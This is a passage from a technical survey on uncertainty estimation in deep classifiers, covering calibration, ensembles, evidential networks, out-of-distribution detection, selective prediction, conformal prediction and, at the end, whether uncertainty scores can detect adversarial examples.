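| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Reuters news articles | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The Reuters classifier was already well calibrated, so recalibration could improve it only slightly. More flexible corrections often did worse than simpler ones. Matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, raised the CIFAR-100 network's calibration error to 25.49% because it overfitted the 5,000 images set aside for calibration.

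*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest designs at the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. So although overconfidence is common in networks from the mid-2010s, it does not follow from size or accuracy alone.

Temperature scaling uses the same T for every image, so two images with the same scores get the same confidence, even if one is ambiguous and the other is unlike anything in the training set. The method also relies on future images resembling the ones used to choose T.

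### Bayesian networks and dropout

A Bayesian network supplies the several models that the entropy formula needs. Statisticians call its probabilities for the possible weight settings the prior before training and the posterior, p(θ | D), after the data D have updated them. To make a prediction, the method averages over the posterior, in practice by drawing M settings from it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

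Where the data leave several answers open, the sampled networks should disagree, and the formula counts their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

Researchers approximate the posterior over a large network's weights because they cannot compute it exactly. The Laplace approximation trains an ordinary network and fits a normal distribution around the final weights, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. Variational inference trains the parameters of a simple family of distributions, often a separate normal distribution for each weight, to match the posterior as closely as possible. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is accurate if run for long enough, but this is rarely practical for large networks.

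These shortcuts can miss much of the posterior. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, point out that the Laplace approximation and variational inference often capture only one of its peaks. Suppose half the posterior probability lies around weights that label a rare sign "30" with certainty, and half around weights that label it "80". The true posterior then gives one bit of epistemic uncertainty, but an approximation centred on the first peak predicts "30" with certainty and gives none. Jiménez and colleagues also cite a 2024 report that the estimated epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks can collapse as the networks get larger.

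A better approximation to Bayesian inference would fix only part of the problem. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) warn that priors chosen for convenience can lead to unreasonable uncertainty estimates. Even exact Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and it does not guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates when the data distribution changes.

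Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest of these approximations to set up. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In 2016 Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, passing each image through the network many times and treating the varying outputs as samples from an approximate posterior. The method requires training only one network, but each prediction takes many passes.

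The Bayesian interpretation of dropout is open to doubt, because a posterior depends on the training data, while engineers often set the dropout rate before training. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues think dropout is more plausibly an average over many networks that share weights. This led them to try averaging networks that don't share weights.

### Deep ensembles

Their original recipe has four steps:

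1. Give each of five networks its own random starting weights.
2. Train each one on the whole training set in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy as the loss.
3. Optionally, apply the fast gradient sign method to each training image with a budget of 1% of the input range, and add the loss on the altered image to the loss on the original.
4. Average the five sets of probabilities.

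An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network, and five times as much storage, although the networks can train in parallel. Statisticians usually vary the members of an ensemble by training each on a random resample of the data, but this made the results worse here. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more. Random starting weights and shuffling the data made the networks differ enough.

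On ImageNet, the error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. The cross-entropy on test images fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then to 0.789, so the first few extra networks brought most of the benefit. On handwritten digits and house numbers, ensembles clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of forward passes, though dropout required training only one network.

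In regression, disagreement between networks is a poor measure of total uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks to predict the release years of songs, using only squared error as the loss. The 80% prediction intervals computed from the spread of the networks' predictions contained about 20% of the true years. The networks predicted similar averages, and the spread between them did not include the scatter of true years around those averages. In the full method, each network therefore also predicts a variance, which represents aleatoric uncertainty.

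The third step of the recipe is adversarial training, used here to make the predicted probabilities change smoothly around each training example. It links adversarial learning and uncertainty quantification directly, but weakly. On MNIST, adversarial training improved accuracy, cross-entropy and the Brier score at every ensemble size, and it did better than random changes to the images. On images of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. The ImageNet experiment left it out because of the computation required.

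It made little difference overall on tasks with numerical answers. The table gives the loss on test data (lower is better) for three of the ten datasets.

| Task | One network | One network, adversarially trained | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Energy use of buildings | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.38 |
| Ship propulsion | −5.65 | −4.08 | −5.63 |

Adding adversarial training to the five networks barely changed their results on these datasets. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that adversarial training helps in some cases but is "not strictly necessary". They found that combining five networks improved the uncertainty estimates in every case, so most of the method's success comes from the ensemble.

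Ensembles also miss part of the epistemic uncertainty. All the members train on the same data, so their disagreement shows how much the answer depends on the random seed, but not how much it would change with a different sample of data. To measure both effects, Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 freshly drawn artificial datasets. An ordinary ensemble of ten gave a smaller epistemic estimate than this reference, as did every other method they tested, including ensembles trained on resampled data.

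An error shared by every network in an ensemble is harder to detect. Suppose every network predicts 10 where the true average is 12, and the true noise has a variance of 1. The networks learn a variance of about 1 + 2² = 5, because the learned variance includes the squared error of their predictions as well as the noise. Their predictions agree, so the epistemic estimate is close to zero, although better training could remove the error. Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern in a region where the data had almost no noise but the curve was hard to learn. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately.

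### Evidential networks

Evidential networks try to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network in one pass. Instead of one set of probabilities, the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. As *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) sets out, the last layer produces a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class, and the distribution has the parameters

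αₖ = eₖ + 1

If S is the sum of the K parameters, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S. The ratio K/S, often called vacuity, is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. With three classes, the outputs might look like this:

| Evidence | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 | The network knows nothing about this input |
| 9, 9, 9 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.1 | The input is familiar but ambiguous |
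| 27, 0, 0 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.1 | The input is familiar and clear |

The loss has one term that rewards evidence for the correct class and another, weighted by λ, that pulls the output towards zero evidence.

The main objection is that the amount of evidence does not reflect the amount of data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of these losses the best possible output is

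αₖ = 1 + p(k | x) / λ

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k. With three classes and λ = 0.01, the parameters add up to 3 + 100 = 103, whether the network trained on a thousand images or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but here the engineer sets it by choosing λ. In experiments with growing training sets, accuracy rose while the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate also changed with λ, although the ambiguity of the images had not.

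Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, similarly conclude that evidential estimates of epistemic uncertainty may rank one input as less familiar than another, but that their values have no absolute meaning. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) adds that the real spread of a deep network's predictions rarely follows a Dirichlet distribution.

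Defenders reply that a rough signal can be useful. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty away from the training data as a design choice. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) acknowledges that, in theory, its training does not lead to the right distribution, but keeps the method as a heuristic, with early stopping and a term that spreads the output over several explanations. These replies concede the main criticism, because a signal designed as a warning does not measure missing knowledge.

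As a repair, Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network's epistemic uncertainty did shrink as data accumulated, and the network was among the best of the evidential methods they compared. Each prediction still takes one pass, but training takes as much computation as training an ensemble, so the method loses one of its two original advantages.

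### Is the split well defined?

Some critics object to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss to show that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. The result is usually treated as chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact position, speed and spin could predict it better than by guessing. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary a decision about where to stop refining the model. With the smudged speed-limit sign, for example, a map showing that the road runs past a school might settle whether the limit is 30 or 80. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

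This objection is manageable because, once the engineer has fixed the inputs and the data source, it makes sense to ask what the model would learn from more examples of the same kind. The answer holds only for those inputs and that source, so a report of aleatoric uncertainty should state both.

A more damaging problem is that researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means even when the set-up is fixed. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes three incompatible definitions: how much the plausible models disagree, how many plausible models remain, and how far the input lies from the training data. If the data have ruled out all but two models, and each is certain of a different answer, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of one bit under the first definition but nearly as low as it can be under the second.

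The entropy formula can also give a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. Suppose a model initially treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. For the first toss, the formula gives a total uncertainty of 1 bit, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. If the coin has two heads, more tosses would eventually remove the whole bit, because the 0.72 was only the model's initial estimate of how random the coin was. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind in simple models that followed the rules of probability exactly, and the errors shrank as data arrived.

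One proposal replaces the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with quantities that depend on a decision. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. For example, suppose needless braking has a loss of 1, missing a stop sign has a loss of 100, and a sign has a 5% chance of being a stop sign. Braking has an expected loss of 0.95 and driving on has an expected loss of 5, so the car should brake, and its uncertainty is 0.95. With squared error as the loss, this definition gives the variance, and with logarithmic loss it gives the entropy. The reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty after a specified amount of new data. The proposal is clearer than the split, but it requires a loss, a way of gathering data, and a forecast of that data from the same imperfect model.

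### What the methods achieve in practice

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many of these methods in one software package. Their first test measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet after excluding the images with the most uncertain predictions, averaged over all rates of exclusion. An ordinary single network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it included both ensembles that average their members' probabilities and ones that keep a set of probabilities (a credal set). The two evidential methods did worse than the single network. They were also among the worst at recognising unfamiliar images, a task on which ensembles clearly beat the single network. These results weaken the defence of evidential networks as a useful heuristic, at least at this scale.

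A third test concerned active learning, in which the model chooses the examples that people should label next. The model should favour examples with high epistemic uncertainty, which by definition is the part of uncertainty that more data can reduce. On two tabular datasets, however, total uncertainty consistently worked better, and most methods failed to beat a random choice of examples. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic. By contrast, Bickford Smith and colleagues had found that selecting examples by the epistemic term of the entropy formula worked better than selecting them by total entropy. The value of separating out epistemic uncertainty seems to depend on the data and on the quality of the estimate, and Hofman and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a single dataset.

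Researchers can check aleatoric uncertainty more directly when several people have labelled each image. If 60 of 100 people see a cat and 40 see a dog, those shares are a reasonable estimate of the true probabilities. Hofman and colleagues used such votes on CIFAR-10 images to test whether credal sets contained the true probabilities. Methods that succeeded more often produced larger sets, which are less informative.

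Detavernier and De Bock propose robustness quantification, which calculates how wrong the learned distribution could be before the predicted label would change, without estimating epistemic uncertainty. One version depends on the gap between the two most likely classes, measured by the joint probability of the class and the input. Suppose these joint probabilities are 0.019 and 0.001 for a common input, and 0.00019 and 0.00001 for a rare one. The classifier is 95% confident in both cases, but the gap is 100 times smaller for the rare input, so a much smaller error in the model could change its label.

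In tests on standard datasets, this measure could identify unreliable predictions better than uncertainty estimates, and combining the two could work better still. The classifiers were naive Bayes models and generative forests, which learn the joint probability of inputs and labels. This version of the measure does not apply directly to ordinary image networks because they learn only the probability of the label given the image.

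## Unfamiliar inputs: detection, abstention and prediction sets

Engineers usually calibrate a network on images that resemble its training data. After deployment, fog, a new camera or a new type of sign can cause a distribution shift even without an attacker.

### Calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared uncertainty methods on shifted data. They trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly altered versions of it. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They also tested classifiers of handwritten digits, newsgroup posts and clicks on advertisements.

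The table shows the median and upper quartile of each method's expected calibration error across corrupted versions of the photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
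| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method became less well calibrated as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images but fell behind on heavily corrupted ones, because a temperature chosen on clean images does not adjust for the drop in accuracy in fog. Ensembles held up best. Size alone did not explain their advantage, since doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy corruption.

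The ranking differed on other data. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced features in the advertising data, the median calibration error was 9.7% for an uncorrected network, 10.0% for the ensemble and 11.3% for temperature scaling. On shifted digits, variational inference did best despite having the lowest accuracy on clean digits, but it was hard to get working on larger tasks.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* partly revised these findings in 2021. Calibration deteriorated less under shift in newer architectures, and neither model size nor the amount of pre-training fully explained the improvement. But the 2026 road-sign tests in simulated rain showed that the problem persists.

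### Scores for detecting new classes

Fog changes how a sign looks, but a new type of sign has no correct label on the classifier's list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are designed to catch such inputs by scoring every input and flagging those whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the largest softmax output. This value can be misleadingly high. For example, a digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise. But it was usually even more confident on real digits, so a threshold could still separate most digits from the noise.

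The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images get confidence scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.80 and 0.60. The familiar image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

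Hendrycks and Gimpel measured scores of 90% for distinguishing digits from noise and 95% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. The score was only 61% when a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, received blog posts, which resemble newspapers more closely than noise resembles digits.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. If one road sign in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar signs and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones will raise about 53 false alarms for every unfamiliar sign it catches. AUROC does not account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

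Later methods use information that the largest softmax output leaves out:

- The energy score is −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the network's score for class k. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 give the same softmax confidence as 15, 12 and 10, but their energies are −5.05 and −15.05. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input.
- Distance scores compare an image's internal features with those of the training images. One version uses the distance to the k-th nearest training image.
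- Training on outliers, the alternative to GAN-generated images mentioned earlier, penalises confident answers on real images from unrelated collections.

### Benchmark results

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods under common rules. They divided the unfamiliar images into "near" sets, which are hard to tell from the training data, and "far" sets, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near sets contain other small pictures of objects, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. These are some of the AUROC scores:

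| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Training on outliers | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the score. Of the methods in this table, it performed best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. No method was best in every comparison, and the 2016 baseline was still competitive on near images.

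Part of the strong CIFAR-10 result from training on outliers may come from the choice of data. The training outliers and one of the near test sets both come from ImageNet, although they share no classes. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the method raised the near score only from 83.3% to 84.8% and lowered the far score from 90.1% to 89.0%.

Some training methods designed for robustness also improve detection. AugMix, which trains a classifier on mixtures of altered versions of each image, raised ASH's near score on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%. The other five forms of data augmentation tested raised it less.

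### Is a new breed of dog out of distribution?

Whether a classifier should flag an unfamiliar input depends on its labels. Suppose a classifier that distinguishes dogs from cats receives a photograph of a dog breed absent from its training data. It should return "dog", which is still the correct label. A classifier that names breeds has no correct label for the same photograph and should flag it. A detector that measures only how unusual a picture looks cannot get both cases right.

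Zhang, Yang and colleagues use the labels to decide whether an input is out-of-distribution, so a blurry photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution in their benchmark. However, their formal definition can give a different answer. Under that definition, a source is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. An entirely new breed could therefore be out-of-distribution for the dog-or-cat classifier, even though the correct label is still "dog".

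Labels are the better guide to what the classifier should return, since flagging every unusual dog would discard many correct answers. But the formal definition reflects a real risk, because the training data didn't include the breed and the classifier might mistake a hairless dog for a cat. Low confidence would then be reasonable even though a correct label exists.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues use the term full-spectrum detection for a task in which a detector must accept familiar classes in unfamiliar styles or conditions while flagging new classes. Every method they tested performed much worse on this task than on the standard one.

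### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

Scores based on softmax have a further weakness that no choice of threshold can remove. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, published the proof about scaled inputs mentioned earlier. For almost any input x,

maxₖ pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

where pₖ is the softmax output for class k and α is a number that multiplies every input value.

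Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the points at which units switch divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the class scores are linear functions of the input plus constants. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't leave one and later return to it. A line going outwards from the origin must therefore enter a last region and stay there. From then on, the gaps between the scores keep growing. This requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in that region.

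Suppose the scores for two classes in the last region are 0.02α + 1 and 0.01α + 3. They are equal at α = 200, where the confidence is 50%. At α = 1,000 the gap is 8 and the confidence is 99.97%. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the gap, but the confidence still reaches 99.97% at α = 1,800.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested whether the problem also occurs within the permitted range. They scaled random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then set any values outside the range to the nearest limit. Ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images on each of four datasets.

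They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise. For each noise image, they used projected gradient descent to search nearby for the image on which the network was most confident, then trained the network to be less confident on that image. This is adversarial training aimed at confidence instead of labels. The table shows the average confidence of two networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on worst-case noise |
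|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Most confident images found near the noise | 100% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The method worked on noise and on house numbers but made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose objects look most like those in CIFAR-10. The theorem also still applied to the network, so a larger scaling factor would still make it overconfident.

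A change to the architecture can limit overconfidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score eventually outgrows the others as inputs move away from that data, and proves that confidence in the original classes then cannot become arbitrarily high. This guarantee helps little with a new breed of dog, which is much closer to the training data.

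### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable for a given collection of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error on every pair as the training data grow. No algorithm can do this if the collection contains every possible pair.

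One obstacle to detection is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a certain kind of image makes up 10% of the familiar data and 10% of the unfamiliar data. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting this kind of image causes errors on 1% of inputs and flagging it causes errors on 9%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the two figures swap. The better choice therefore depends on how common unfamiliar inputs will be, which cannot be estimated from the training data.

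Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. A finite training sample leaves gaps, and unfamiliar data may lie in any of them. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Small digital colour images meet this condition, but the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits, so the result has little practical use. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so they do not depend on choosing a threshold.

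Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened one of these results and found conditions that make detection possible. They showed that every algorithm can fail on non-overlapping data, even if the detector can be any function and the amount of training data can vary from case to case. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

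Detection is easier if all unfamiliar inputs are more than a known distance τ from the familiar ones. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training data fill the gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if the familiar data also lie in a region of limited size, then for any chosen accuracy a fixed number of examples is enough. That number can be very large, since dividing each side of a ten-dimensional cube into ten parts makes ten billion cells.

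These conditions fit the benchmark results fairly well. Detectors do better on far images, which are the closest match to a guaranteed gap. The theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar data, but not good detectors for particular applications.

### Declining to answer

Detection flags inputs from a different source, whereas selective prediction flags answers that are likely to be wrong for any reason. In selective prediction, the model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or backup system. CSET describes the aim as a system that is useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not.

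Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For example, a classifier that labels all 1,000 signs it is shown and gets 75 wrong has 100% coverage and 7.5% risk.

| Minimum confidence | Signs answered | Errors | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 75 | 100% | 7.5% |
| 70% | 950 | 50 | 95% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 800 | 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
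| 99% | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% |

Declining the 50 signs the model is least certain about avoids 25 errors. Going from 80% to 50% coverage avoids only 15 more errors and sends another 300 signs to the backup. The right threshold depends on how much worse an error is than declining. If it is 20 times as bad, the model should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. That rule requires calibrated confidence, while the error reductions in the table require only a good ranking, with errors concentrated among the least confident answers.

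Large networks differ greatly in how reliably their correct answers receive higher confidence than their wrong ones. In 2023 Ido Galil and others compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it was most confident, whereas EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 99% on its most confident answers, however few were kept.

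A threshold chosen on familiar data can fail when the data change. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test. The classifiers were about 80% accurate on the classes they had learned. With the new classes included, even the best method, an ensemble, was correct on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence.

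### Conformal prediction

A model can also return several possible labels instead of choosing one or declining to answer. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the theory over decades. The most common version works with any trained classifier:

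1. Set aside n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
2. Give each example the score s = 1 − p, where p is the softmax output for its correct label. A high score means that the classifier considered the correct label unlikely.
3. Choose an error rate a and sort the scores. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

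With 99 calibration examples and an error target of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score (100 × 0.9 = 90). If q is 0.8, the method returns every label with a softmax output of at least 0.2. For a smudged sign with outputs of 55% for "30", 35% for "80" and 10% for "60", the set is {30, 80}. A clear sign with 95% for one label gets a set containing only that label.

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy it. If there are no ties, the score of the new example's correct label is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. This score is at most q exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the set contains the correct label with a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

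The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy or calibration, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method makes no assumptions about the model. The guarantee still holds for a poor classifier, but the prediction sets are larger. With too few calibration examples, the sets become useless. For example, with eight examples and a 10% error target, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score. There are only eight scores, so the method has to return every label.

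### Individual inputs and shifted data

The 90% coverage is an average over new inputs and possible calibration sets. A particular set of 99 examples can give lower coverage, since coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

Coverage can also be very poor for some inputs even when the average is high. Suppose 90% of signs are clear and 10% are in fog. If the sets contain the correct label for 98% of the clear signs but only 18% of the foggy ones, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. This meets a 90% guarantee, even though the sets usually omit the correct label in fog.

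*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* reports proofs that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input under arbitrary continuous distributions. An image with continuous values almost never occurs twice, so its coverage can't be checked on repeated examples. An engineer can instead calibrate clear and foggy signs separately, which guarantees 90% coverage for each group. This requires enough labelled examples of both and a reliable way to tell them apart.

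A shift breaks the guarantee because the new input is no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. If every sign in the example were in fog, coverage would fall from 90% to 18%. For a new type of sign, coverage would be zero because the method cannot return the correct label.

### Corrections for a shift

In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and others extended conformal prediction to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Their method weights each calibration example by

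w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

the density of x in the new data divided by its density in the calibration data. Suppose the share of foggy signs rises from 10% to 50%, and signs within each group stay the same. A foggy example then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a clear one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The threshold moves to the point below which 90% of the total weight lies, with the new input's own weight included in the total.

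The guarantee is exact only if the weights are correct. In practice an engineer has to estimate them, usually by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The calibration data must also include every kind of input that occurs in use. If they contain no foggy images, for example, weighting cannot make up for the gap. Uneven weights also make the data less informative, so the 100 calibration signs in this example provide only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

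Other corrections make different assumptions. If the classes become more or less common but each still looks the same, the method can weight examples by the change in class frequency. If an engineer can bound the shift, no weights are necessary. When no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points between the calibration data and the new data, coverage can fall by at most 5 points, from 90% to 85%. Calibrating for 95% would restore the 90% but make the sets larger. The bound is hard to justify, however, because the size of a future shift is usually unknown.

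For data that keep changing, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the error target after every prediction in 2021:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − eₜ)

Here a is the desired error rate, aₜ is the target in use at time t, γ is a step size, and eₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses the correct label.

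Over a long enough period, the error rate approaches 10% no matter how the data change. The method needs no assumption about the shift, but it needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. A forecaster of electricity demand gets that answer the next day, while a car that misreads a sign may never get it. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the errors could all occur during one week of fog.

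## Can uncertainty estimates protect against an attacker?

An engineer who cannot stop attacks from changing a classifier's answers might still hope to detect them. The argument for using uncertainty estimates to do so is short:

1. Adversarial examples lie away from the training data.
2. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data.
3. High uncertainty therefore exposes adversarial examples.

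Both premises are plausible. Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, called the data manifold, and there is no reason to expect an image to stay inside it after a change that means nothing to a person. The second premise describes what epistemic uncertainty is supposed to measure. But the conclusion requires uncertainty to rise at every harmful image within the attacker's budget, not just in general, because an attacker searches for exceptions.

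### Early support

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built two detectors on this argument. The first estimates how densely the training images surround an input, using activations from the network's last hidden layer. The second runs the image through the network 50 times with dropout switched on and measures how much the outputs vary:

U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ‖² − ‖p̄‖²

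Here pₜ is the list of class probabilities from pass t, p̄ is the average of these lists, and T is the number of passes. Two passes that give 90%/10% and 10%/90% have a variance of 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, and two identical passes have a variance of zero.

The table shows how often an attacked image had a higher dropout variance than the original.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 92.2% | 74.7% |
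| Many steps, stopping at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Many steps, continuing well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Optimisation-based, changing few pixels | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The 4.0% figure is a serious problem for the second premise. An attack that stops at the first error leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where the dropout passes give different predictions. If the attack continues, the image probably ends up deep inside the wrong class, where the predictions match again. Dropout variance may therefore reflect the distance to a boundary more than the distance to the training data.

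The density estimate fell for 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images in that row, so the two detectors partly made up for each other's misses. Combined, they reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10 across all the attacks. None of those attacks was designed to evade a detector.

### A test of ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, including these two, and defeated each one with attacks designed for it. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

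Their results also cast doubt on the first premise. On CIFAR-10, 80% of their adversarial examples had a higher density score than the original image. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite, but they used an attack that changes few pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner kept the straight-line distance between the original and altered images small. The higher scores do not prove that the altered images lie among natural photographs, because the density is computed from the network's own activations, which an attacker can manipulate. An attacker can therefore also mislead a detector that relies on those activations.

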